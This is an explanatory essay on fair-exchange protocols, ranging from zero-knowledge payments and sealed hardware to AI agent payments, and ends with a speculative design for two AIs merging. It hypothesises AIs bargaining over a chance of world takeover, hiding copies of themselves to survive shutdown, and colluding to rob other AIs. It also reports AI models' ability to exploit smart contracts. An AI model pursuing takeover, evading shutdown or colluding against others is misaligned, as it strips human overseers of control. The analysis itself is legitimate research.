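The program represents the solution as a long list of values, including nine for each cell, one for every digit it might contain. The value is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. One part of the proof is a sum in which each value multiplies its own parameter, and random masks hide the total. If Alice sets all these parameters to zero except the one for a 5 in the top left cell, the other terms and the masks disappear. The sum is then zero unless that cell contains a 5.

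Bob's program checked its own proof before sending it, and one version of the attack failed this check. Campanelli and colleagues then found parameters that let a leaking proof pass, and tested the attack on the unmodified program.

*Breaking, fixing, and extending zero-knowledge contingent payments* (2017), a post on Princeton's technology policy blog, traced the problem only to the decision to trust the buyer with the setup, so Maxwell's original idea survived. Alice and Bob can generate the parameters together, or Bob can check Alice's parameters thoroughly, which takes more computing. Campanelli and colleagues also proposed repairs that needed less computing, but Fuchsbauer showed two years later that these were flawed too.

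Their paper raised a different difficulty with selling proofs. Suppose Alice offers to pay a storage company for evidence that it still has her files. If the company first proves that it holds such evidence, she learns that her files are still there and can leave without paying. The same goes for a software company that offers a reward for bugs, since learning that a bug exists may be enough to make it delay a release.

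In Campanelli and colleagues' solution, the storage company publishes a hash and proves only that it knows the number behind the hash if it has the evidence, and almost certainly doesn't know it otherwise. Alice learns whether the company has the evidence only when it reveals the number to collect her payment.

### Complaining after the sale

Zero-knowledge proofs take a lot of computing for large files. *FairSwap* (Dziembowski and colleagues, 2018) avoids them by assuming that the seller is honest unless the buyer can prove otherwise. A contract on the Ethereum ledger acts as the judge:

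1. Bob sends Alice the encrypted file, along with an encrypted record of every step in the calculation that checks it. He registers a commitment to the key with the contract.
2. Alice pays the price into the contract.
3. Bob reveals the key to the contract.
4. Alice decrypts the file and repeats the calculation. If she finds an error, she sends the contract a short proof and gets her money back. If she doesn't complain in time, Bob can collect the payment.

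The contract never has to read the whole file. Suppose the file has eight parts. The calculation hashes them in pairs to give four hashes, hashes those in pairs to give two, and hashes those two to give one, which should match a fingerprint that Alice already has. If Bob replaces the fifth part with rubbish but leaves the hash of the fifth and sixth parts unchanged, that hash no longer matches them. If he changes that hash to match, the hash above it no longer matches. If he changes every hash above it as well, the last one differs from the fingerprint. At least one step must be wrong, and the contract only needs to repeat that step.

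Alice also has to show that the values in her complaint are the ones Bob sent. For a file with a million parts, her proof consists of four chains of about 20 hashes each. Dziembowski and colleagues put the cost of a sale at about $1.73, at a time when storing one megabyte on Ethereum would have cost more than $500.

The saving puts Alice at risk, because she pays even for rubbish if her computer is offline during the complaint period. A complaint can also expose part of a confidential file, because everything the contract reads is public. *OptiSwap* (Eckey, Faust and Schlosser, 2019) made sales cheaper when both parties are honest and added protection against a party that tries to run up the other's fees.

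*Atomic and Fair Data Exchange via Blockchain* (Tas, Seres and colleagues, 2024) moved the check back to before the payment, using a form of encryption designed for the purpose. The method treats a file as a list of numbers that lie on a curve. For example, 3, 5 and 7 are the values of 2*x* + 1 when *x* is 1, 2 and 3. Alice has a short commitment from the start that fixes the formula for the curve.

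Bob encrypts the numbers and proves that they match the commitment, without revealing them or the decryption key. He also gives Alice a verification key. *Plaintext-Scale Fair Data Exchange* (2025) explains that the ledger can use this verification key to test whether a decryption key is the right one. Alice locks her payment, and Bob collects it by revealing the decryption key. The ledger handles only one key, however large the file is, and Alice doesn't have to file a complaint by a deadline.

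Tas and colleagues published code for the protocol, which they thought Ethereum's full nodes could use to sell data. These computers store certain bulk data, while the block headers contain only commitments to it.

### Goods that match a useless description

These protocols can show that the goods match a description, but the buyer still needs a description they can trust. A buyer of a popular film can look up its hash. Ersoy, Genç and colleagues point out in *Practical Exchange for Unique Digital Goods* that a buyer of something unique may have to rely on the seller for the description. If Bob supplies both the file and its hash, a match doesn't prove that the file is any good.

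The alternative is to prove something about the content, as the Sudoku seller does. This is easy for Sudoku because the rules completely define a correct solution. *Optimistic Verifiable Claims* (2026), a proposal for bidding on manufacturing work, notes that fair exchange protocols can confirm a hash or the release of a key, but not that a hidden design can be printed. Zero-knowledge proofs could verify such properties, though they may be too slow and complicated for routine bidding.

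The buyer also has to know what to ask. Stephenson and colleagues imagine someone who wants a forklift and receives proof that the item for sale can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, when the item is actually an elephant. A seller cannot safely answer every question, because some answers are valuable in themselves. During the Second World War, rival programmes that learned only that the Manhattan Project had achieved a controlled chain reaction would have known which approaches to drop.

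### When both sides sell secrets

Suppose Alice and Bob want to swap secrets, with no money involved. They send each other encrypted files, hashes of the keys and proofs that the files are correct. Each now needs only the other's key. If Alice publishes hers first, Bob can read her file and withhold his key.

In a sale, the ledger protects Bob because it already holds Alice's coins, but in this swap it holds nothing it could give Alice if Bob withholds his key. It can't hold the two keys, because everything on it is public. Alice and Bob also can't use one key for both files, the way one number opens both locks in an atomic swap, because whoever chose the key could read the other's file immediately. So they must still either release the keys bit by bit or find a third party that can keep a secret.

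Alice and Bob could instead use coins and treat the swap as two sales. Suppose each values the other's secret at 50 and would lose 20 by giving up their own. Each locks up 50 in coins, which the other can collect by publishing the key to their secret. Bob publishes his key and collects 50. Alice now has his secret and could withhold her key, but she would gain 50 and lose only 20 by publishing it, so she does. The payments cancel out, and each has gained 30.

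If Alice's circumstances change and keeping her secret becomes worth 60 to her, she won't publish it. Bob then has 50 in coins instead of a secret worth 50 to him. The coins protect him only if they will still buy him something of equal value.

### Negotiating inside sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that runs a program without letting the computer's owner read or alter it, so it can keep a secret and follow set rules. The hardware can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running. The tamper-proof chips of 2005 worked on the same principle, but they only compared an item with its description. A modern environment can run an AI agent that reads the secret and judges what it is worth.

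Stephenson and colleagues propose using such an environment as an unbreakable non-disclosure agreement. An inventor and an investor each send in an agent. The investor gives its agent a budget, and the inventor's agent reveals the invention to the investor's agent. The two agents then bargain over the price. If both accept, the invention goes to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either refuses, the environment deletes everything, including what the investor's agent has learned.

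In their model, the invention is worth ω with the investor's help, and the inventor could earn a fraction α₀ of that alone. Without protection, the investor can use whatever it has seen without paying, so the inventor shows it nothing. The inventor ends up with α₀ω and the investor with nothing. Inside the environment, the agents split the gain from a deal equally, which gives a price of

ω(1 + α₀)/2.

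If the invention is worth 100 and the inventor could earn 40 alone, the deal adds 60. The investor pays 70, so each side gains 30. The main theorem is that full disclosure at this price is the only equilibrium, as long as the agents serve their owners perfectly and the hardware can protect a secret of that value.

Stephenson and colleagues then relax both conditions. Suppose inventions are worth anything from 0 to 100, the inventor's share is 60 per cent, and the investor's agent makes random pricing errors. The inventor's agent rejects any offer that is too low, so half the deals fail. The investor still makes a profit on average if the errors stay below 40 in either direction. If the investor caps its agent's budget at 60, it can still profit with errors of up to 60. This shows only that the arrangement is better than making no deals, even when the investor's agent misprices inventions.

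The hardware is a bigger worry, since attackers periodically break into such environments. Stephenson and colleagues would split the secret among several providers, so that stealing it takes a conspiracy. In their example, five cloud companies each hold a share and any three can reconstruct the secret. They assume a 4.4 per cent chance that three conspirators get caught, which would cost each of them about $7.5 billion in lost business. Each conspirator would otherwise gain a third of the secret's value. Conspiracy therefore pays if

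0.956 × (value/3) > 0.044 × $7.5 billion,

which is true for any secret worth more than about $1 billion. For a more valuable invention, the inventor would disclose only a part worth that much.

Stephenson and colleagues call their assumptions somewhat ad hoc, and the limit is very sensitive to them. They assume that a conspiracy gets much more conspicuous as it grows. If each company's breach were instead an independent event with the same 0.5 per cent chance of detection, the limit would fall to about $340 million. The calculation also depends on customers being able to punish the companies by leaving.

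Sealed hardware could also swap two secrets without coins if Alice and Bob each had an environment that held both secrets and opened only when a ledger recorded the word "release". The ledger would accept that entry only after both environments had confirmed that they held the right items. Bob then couldn't open his copy without creating a public record that let Alice open hers. A single environment on Bob's computer would not be enough, because Bob could block the message that carries his secret to Alice. Even with two environments, Alice and Bob would have to trust the ledger and the hardware, and the environments would have to be able to tell the real ledger from a forgery.

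### Whether AI agents recognise a sealed environment

The theorem predicts that an inventor's agent will disclose everything once doing so is safe. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested ten language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, in the role of the inventor's agent. The models answered an investor's question about each of ten inventions. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored how much each model, including itself, disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

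| What the agent learned about its environment | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not sealed | 0.30 |
| It was sealed | 0.45 |
| It was sealed, and an attestation check passed | 0.47 |
| It was sealed, but the check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models reacted sensibly to a failed check, which made them disclose less. A passed check had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by about 71 per cent. This matters because a deal depends on a passed check reassuring the models, and it did not do so reliably.

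Bottazzi and Park used no sealed hardware, and the attestations were fake. They could not have read and scored the answers in a real sealed environment. They also treated disclosure as a sign of confidence, although a model may withhold information for other reasons. An earlier trial with the board game *Diplomacy* had a similar result. AI players formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate in a supposedly sealed setting.

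An agent inside such an environment can rely only on the messages it receives, so some distrust is reasonable. Its owner is better placed to check the attestation from outside before loading the secret, and can then instruct the agent to disclose it. The results are therefore stronger evidence against letting the agent decide whether to disclose than against the hardware.

### What AI agents use now

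Most protocols for exchange between AI agents are still proposals or prototypes. Industry has concentrated on authorising payments. Google's AP2 protocol standardises how an agent gets permission to spend its owner's money, but an agent with valid permission can still pay and receive nothing. Taylor, Gerhart and Thyagarajan (2026) point out in *How To Make Delegated Payments on Bitcoin* that AP2 leaves this problem of fair exchange unsolved.

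Taylor and colleagues' own protocol uses adaptor signatures, which are payment signatures that the seller can complete only by using the secret for sale. The buyer can then work out the secret from the completed signature. The buyer doesn't need to store any long-term keys and sends a single request to a group of proxies, which carry out the purchase without learning what they have bought. The protocol is secure as long as fewer than a set number of the proxies conspire, so the proxies are a trusted third party whose power is divided among them. A prototype with up to 30 proxies needs only milliseconds of computing, and its ledger fees are no higher than those for an ordinary payment.

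*Agent TCP/IP* (Muttoni and Zhao, 2025) describes a system in which agents license training data and other intellectual property to one another on a ledger called Story. The buyer accepts the terms by creating a licence token, and the seller then sends the data. Muttoni and Zhao say that doing both at once makes the exchange "atomic and trustless", but in their sample code the seller's agent waits for the payment and the token before it sends the data in an ordinary message. Nothing in the code returns the payment if the data never arrives, so the buyer has to rely on the seller or on the legal contract attached to the licence. The software to connect the system to common agent frameworks was still in development when they wrote.

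*Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026) comes closer to a fair exchange. It proposes that agents buy documents by Maxwell's method, with an encrypted document, a hashed key and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the key will decrypt a document whose hash matches the one the buyer received earlier. As with any unique item, the proof doesn't show that the document is worth buying.

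A sealed environment could also help parties who only want to agree on terms. *Agenda*, a 2026 research programme on infrastructure for trading with AIs whose goals partly conflict with ours, gives the example of an AI that believes it has a 20 per cent chance of taking over the world but would prefer to bargain for a share of resources. Its developers have hidden defences that cut that chance to 5 per cent. Neither side can prove its strength without revealing the plans or defences it relies on.

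The proposed solution is a "negotiation box", into which each side sends a delegate that knows its secrets. The delegates bargain and announce only the result, and the two sides then destroy the box and wipe the delegates' memories. This would suit the merging AIs in the earlier forum debate, which could not agree on terms without exposing hidden advantages. They might need to give the box only their information, instead of giving an arbiter control of all their resources.

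Some information would escape anyway, because the terms would partly reveal how strong each side was. The AI would also need to know that the box was not a trap to make it confess. The environment for inventors and investors releases both the invention and the payment, but the negotiation box produces only an agreement. *Agenda* suggests using track records, escrow and cryptographic commitments to make both sides keep to it, but accepts that none would be enough on its own when the stakes are highest.

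## An AI merger attempted with these protocols

In a merger, each AI hands over everything it owns and so risks losing all of it. No published work seems to apply a fair exchange protocol to a merger. Recent research on agreements between AIs covers related problems, but much of it assumes that a device for making the agreements binding already exists.

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), for example, agents propose a joint plan and then each choose whether to commit to it. The plan binds them only if all commit, and otherwise each acts as it likes. This has the same conditional form as the fallback rule, but the model assumes a device that makes the agents keep to the plan. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) has agents built on language models write their own contracts. One problem it covers is the hold-up problem, in which one agent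 gives something up early and depends on another for a larger benefit later, as an AI does when it hands over its resources first.

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, come closest to a working mechanism. An AI agent runs inside a sealed program called the Airlock, which also holds the money and documents at stake. The Airlock carries out an action only if the agent first supplies a correct mathematical proof that the action keeps to the contract. In the main example, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip for a family, and the Airlock holds a passport and 300 euros. The agent can't book a hotel rated below 7 out of 10 or send the passport to anyone except the consulate, because no valid proof exists for either action. Once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the visa has come through, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family.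 If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets its money back.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds even if the agent is malicious. The proof assumes that the agent can reach what the contract protects only through the Airlock. A travel agency's software can meet this condition because it starts with no access. An AI that already runs power stations would first have to put them under the Airlock's control, which is the transfer problem again.

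### From agreement to shutdown

The merger could fail before any transfer begins if the two AIs cannot agree. A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a disputed resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before learning that their claims total 120 per cent.

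The agenda also discusses limiting the damage by having the AIs promise to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The loser would still have to hand over what it had lost in the simulation, so this needs a safe transfer too. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* shows that self-interested AIs would adopt some arrangements of this general kind, but it assumes that commitments are perfectly credible and that neither AI commits in response to the other. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks the argument may hold without the second assumption, but has not yet checked this fully.

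Suppose A and B do agree. The merger below combines Herlihy's atomic swap with the joint machine. This combination is inferred from the two designs, and nobody has tested it or proved it secure.

1. A and B build the joint machine at a site both can watch. They load it with their agreed goals, the fallback rule and an inventory of what each must hand over.
2. The machine picks a secret number and publishes its hash.
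3. At noon on Monday, A locks its assets under the hash. The machine can collect them by showing the number before noon on Wednesday, after which they return to A.
4. At 2 pm, B sees A's locks and locks its own assets under the same hash, with a deadline of noon on Tuesday.
5. The machine compares the locks with the inventories. If anything is missing, it does nothing and both AIs get their assets back.
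6. If everything is there, the machine collects B's assets, waits until the transfer is final, and then collects A's.
7. A and B shut down, and the machine starts on the agreed plan.

The machine chooses the number because A would otherwise have nearly a day to decide whether it still wanted the deal, as Alice does in an ordinary swap. The staggered deadlines let the machine finish one transfer before it starts the other. If its claim on B's assets fails, it does not claim A's. If that claim succeeds but the machine then breaks down for a whole day, it can end up with only B's assets, which the fallback rule requires it to use as B would have.

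The hash has a much smaller role here than in an atomic swap, where Alice reveals the number Bob needs when she makes her claim. In the merger, the machine collects both sets of assets, and only its program links the two transfers. A lock that opened with the machine's signature would work just as well.

Herlihy's guarantee doesn't cover this arrangement either. It requires a path of transfers from each party to every other, but here both AIs give assets to the machine and the machine gives none back. The machine serves their goals in return, and no ledger can record or enforce that. A and B therefore rely on the machine at least as much as on the ledgers.

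### What A and B can lock, check and return

The timetable assumes that A and B can lock everything they own. The table shows how fully each of five items can be locked, and whether the machine can check it, return it if the merger fails and prevent it from being copied.

| Item | Lock it? | Check it? | Return it? | Prevent copying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger assets | Yes | Yes, if the owner declares them | Yes, at the deadline | No need, because ownership depends on the record |
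| Computing accounts and keys | Only through an independent provider or chip | Yes, by logging in | Yes, if the provider restores access | No, but the machine can change the keys |
| Model weights | Yes, in encrypted form | Partly, by a hash and by tests | No, once someone has read them | Only by watching every way out |
| Physical plant | The title, but not the plant | By inspection | Only if the holder gives it up or someone seizes it | No need, but the old owner may keep a way in |
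| Each AI's shutdown | No | Only on computers the other AI knows about | Only if a copy survives | No |

Only the ledger assets pass all four tests. Computing accounts come close if an outside company runs the data centre, because that company can move an account to the machine and back. If A owns the data centre, A's control of the building limits how secure an account there can be, so the account belongs with the physical plant.

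Model weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how a neural network behaves. A hash can show that A has delivered the file it promised, but not that A runs on that file. *Proof of Collusion* suggests that proving what A runs on might require sealed chips, secure start-up and audits of chip factories.

Copying is harder to rule out than a false file. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how two distrustful parties can both monitor the data going in and out of a building. The data passes through an optical splitter, which contains no electronics and can't alter the signal, and each party examines the light on its own computers. A file as large as a set of weights would be hard to send out unnoticed. But A could have copied the weights before anyone installed the splitters, or have computers in a building B doesn't know about.

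The same gap affects the shutdown. If the machine already controls the computers A runs on, the machine can switch A off, so A does not have to be trusted to do it. But the machine cannot switch off a copy that runs elsewhere. The last two columns of the table also conflict, because A can come back after a failed merger only if a copy of it survives, and the shutdown is meant to prevent that. The machine could hold one sealed copy of each AI until the merger was final, but it could not show that no other copies existed.

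A hidden copy may matter less than it seems. If B hides a copy of itself and 5 of its 100 units, the machine has 195 and the copy has 5, so the copy would be unlikely to win a war. It would be dangerous mainly if B had also found or planted a flaw in the machine, and B had ample opportunity to look for one while inspecting it.

### A deposit of 60

In the running example, B moves last and gains 60 by keeping everything, so it must stand to lose at least that much if it does. Traders in atomic swaps can put down deposits, but a merging AI has nothing left to deposit because everything it owns is already part of the deal.

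B's early transfers could serve as a deposit for its later ones. Suppose each AI's 100 consists of 10 in ledger assets, 15 in computing accounts, 15 in weights and designs, and 60 in physical plant. A has handed over everything, and B has locked only its ledger assets. If the machine keeps these whenever B fails to finish, B loses 10 by leaving but still gains 50 overall. If an independent provider also holds B's accounts, B loses 25 by leaving and its overall gain falls to 35. The weights and designs add nothing to the deposit because B keeps a copy, and neither does the plant, because B has yet to deliver it.

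The fallback rule can make up the difference by reducing the 80 that B would otherwise get from A's resources. With 25 of its own assets at stake, B will finish if the rule keeps more than 35 of the 80 out of its reach. With nothing at stake, B would finish only if the rule kept back more than 60. So a weak deposit and a fallback rule that protects only part of A's resources can be enough together, even when neither would be enough alone.

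However, ledger assets could be worth much less as a deposit than their price suggests. Coins have value because people will trade things for them. If B ended up with nearly all the factories and power stations, A could buy very little with B's forfeited coins, and B would hardly miss them.

A deposit that stays where it is would avoid this. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay largely about deals between great powers, suggests that each side could install AI-controlled systems that would damage it if it broke the agreement. In a merger, B could rig plant worth more than 60 to destroy itself unless B completed the handover. A would get nothing back if B defected, but B would have no reason to defect. Forethought warns that each side may find it hard to verify that the other's system works as intended. The device could also go off by accident,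 and anyone who gained control of it could blackmail B.

### Ledgers and chips that neither AI can overpower

Every lock in the timetable depends on a ledger that A and B can't rewrite. If A and B ran all the computers behind a ledger like Bitcoin, then unless their computing power was exactly equal, one of them would have more than half of it and so control the record. Some other ledgers confirm an entry only when two-thirds of the votes support it, so an AI with more than a third of the votes could delay its partner's claim past the deadline.

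An AI might not need a majority if it could find a flaw in the software. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a test based on 117 serious flaws in smart contracts, the programs that run on a ledger. On tasks that required draining a contract's funds, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. The flaws were already public, and OpenAI notes that heavily used contracts get more scrutiny and may be harder to attack. The test also leaves out attacks that depend on precise timing or on more than one ledger, so it barely tests the weak points particular to atomic swaps.

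Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested AIs on contracts that real attackers had exploited. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 developed attacks worth $4.6 million in total on contracts first exploited after the models' knowledge cutoffs, so the models could not have learned the original attacks in training.

AIs have also found flaws in the ledgers themselves. According to Bloomberg's *Crypto Token’s 50% Wipeout Shows Magnitude of AI-Hacking Threat*, a security researcher used Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, a day after the model's release, to find a flaw in the cryptocurrency Zcash that would have let an attacker counterfeit unlimited coins. Human experts had missed it for more than four years. The price fell by about half after the disclosure, so a deposit in Zcash would have lost about half its value without anyone stealing it.

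BTC-ECHO's *KI entdeckt kritische Sicherheitslücke im Ethereum-Netzwerk* reports that the Ethereum Foundation's AI agents found a different kind of flaw. An attacker could have remotely crashed validators, the computers that confirm Ethereum's transactions. A cheat might need only an outage in the last hours before a deadline. The agents also raised many false alarms, and the developers spent more effort separating these from real flaws than finding flaws.

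In both cases, defenders found the flaw and fixed it, and two merging AIs could search their ledger together too. But B would need only one flaw that A had missed, and could hide it until A's assets were locked. A would also have to guess how good B was at finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* concludes that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was a big jump in the ability to exploit weaknesses in code. Some early comparisons did not show this jump because the models were already scoring close to the maximum. If B had made a similar jump in private, A might trust a ledger that was safe only against an older version of B.

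Chips have the same weakness, and A or B may also own the factories that make them. The joint machine is better placed because it would have both AIs' defences from the start and nearly all their resources once the transfer was complete. It is most vulnerable just before the transfer, when it already has a lot of responsibility but still has very little power.

### Five AIs, and the last two

Five AIs that want to merge don't need a third party if at most two of them will defect. This is the honest-majority exception to the impossibility results. Each AI uses secret sharing to split the keys to its assets into five pieces, one for each member, and any three pieces are enough to use the keys.

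A group of five can tolerate two defectors, a group of three or four can tolerate one, and a group of two can't tolerate any. If the AIs merge one pair at a time, each merger leaves fewer separate AIs to enforce the next. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) studies groups that merge step by step, and finds conditions under which *n* players unite in at most *n* − 1 moves. But it assumes the agreements are binding, and nobody is left to enforce the last move, which is the difficulty Dai raised in 2008. Five AIs could avoid the problem by merging all at once, while they still had an honest majority.

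Counting each AI equally can be misleading when their power is unequal. Suppose one AI has 300 units of power and the other four have 50 each. If the strong AI defects, the others can open its files and collect its coins, but they can't take its power stations by force, because it is stronger than all four together. Giving out the pieces of each key in proportion to power would make things worse, since the strong AI could then reconstruct everyone's keys by itself.

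The AIs may also be hard to count. *How to Count AIs*, a legal article about liability, points out that AIs can copy, split, merge and swarm, and that even today a single agent is often a group of instances based on several models. If three of the five AIs were secretly copies of one AI, that AI would hold a majority of the pieces.

Even five separate AIs of equal strength might not stay honest. Suppose each has 100 and would gain 20 by merging. Any three of them could use their pieces to rob the other two of resources worth 200, which would be worth 160 to the thieves at the running example's rate. Each thief would gain about 53. The AIs therefore have an incentive to violate the assumption that at most two will defect. An AI invited to join such a plot might still refuse, because its two partners could rob it next.

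### Why rivals might stay separate

No published work debates AI mergers in these terms, so the arguments for and against are inferences from the limits above and from research on other agreements.

One reason to expect rivals to stay separate is that the protocols work best for ledger assets, which might be a small part of what powerful AIs own. For everything else, A has to rely on the machine being sound and on B's inventory being complete. B's record of keeping its promises doesn't help much, because a merger happens once and the victim can't retaliate afterwards. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that very high stakes may put an agent under extreme pressure to defect, even if people can vouch for its everyday behaviour.

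Outsiders who could act as referees may not want to. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that better cooperation between agents could disadvantage those outside the group, such as humans who are less able to use the same technology. People running an independent ledger would have good reason to block transfers to an AI that might soon dominate them.

A and B can also cooperate without merging. Suppose each could gain 15 through trade while keeping its own resources, so that merging would add only 5 more. If a failed merger would leave A with nothing, A should go first only if it is more than 115/120, or about 96 per cent, confident that B will follow. When the alternative was no deal at all, the threshold was 83 per cent. This is probably the best argument on this side, because it holds even if the protocols are fairly reliable, but it is much weaker if trade between the AIs is itself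 hard to enforce.

### Why they might merge anyway

The impossibility results rule out a perfectly fair exchange, but A and B don't need one. Forethought points out that an attractive enough deal doesn't have to be guaranteed to work, especially if the parties have a fairly robust way to recover what they staked.

How much risk A should accept depends on what it can expect if it stays separate. In the running example, staying separate guarantees A 100. If A and B are likely to end up at war, staying separate might be worth only 60 to A, and A should go first if it is more than 50 per cent confident in B.

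Forethought gives an example with much higher stakes. Two powers each have 10 units of resources. If they race, each has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage, which would give the winner 10,000 units and leave the loser with 1. Both value each tenfold increase in resources equally, so the race is worth as much to them as a guaranteed 100 units. An equal split would give each of them 5,000. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, 5,000 units count as 3.7, 100 as 2 and 1 as 0. A power should therefore prefer the split to the race if its chance of ending up with 5,000 is above 2/3.7, or 54 per cent, even if it would otherwise be left with 1.

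How much risk of betrayal an AI would accept in order to merge depends heavily on what it wants. An AI that values every extra paperclip equally would be almost indifferent between 5,000 units and an even chance of 10,000, so it would accept very little risk to get a split. It would have a strong reason to merge only if fighting would destroy a lot, or if the joint machine could do much more with the same resources.

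A and B could also reduce the gain from defecting before the final handover. Forethought suggests that rival powers might gradually centralise functions they both perform, as members of the European Union did with trade policy and currency, so that each comes to depend on the other. Suppose A closes its chip factories and B closes its power stations. If B then seized A's resources, the break-up might reduce the value of B's own assets from 100 to less than 40. Even with the 80 it took from A, B would have less than 120, so it would do better to finish the merger. This works as an exit cost of more than 60 without anyone having to hold a deposit, but it would not deter B if B could take over A's power stations and run them itself.

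Many of the other tools may exist before any AI needs them for a merger. *Does the grand coalition form?* argues that binding agreements are more realistic among software agents than among states, because escrowed collateral, bonds that a party forfeits by leaving and shared protocols are already available and cheap. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* expects a market for such devices, since they make more deals possible, but cautions that users may find ways around some of them. Years of ordinary trade would expose many of the flaws that people or AIs could exploit for a small profit, but not a flaw that B was saving for a merger.
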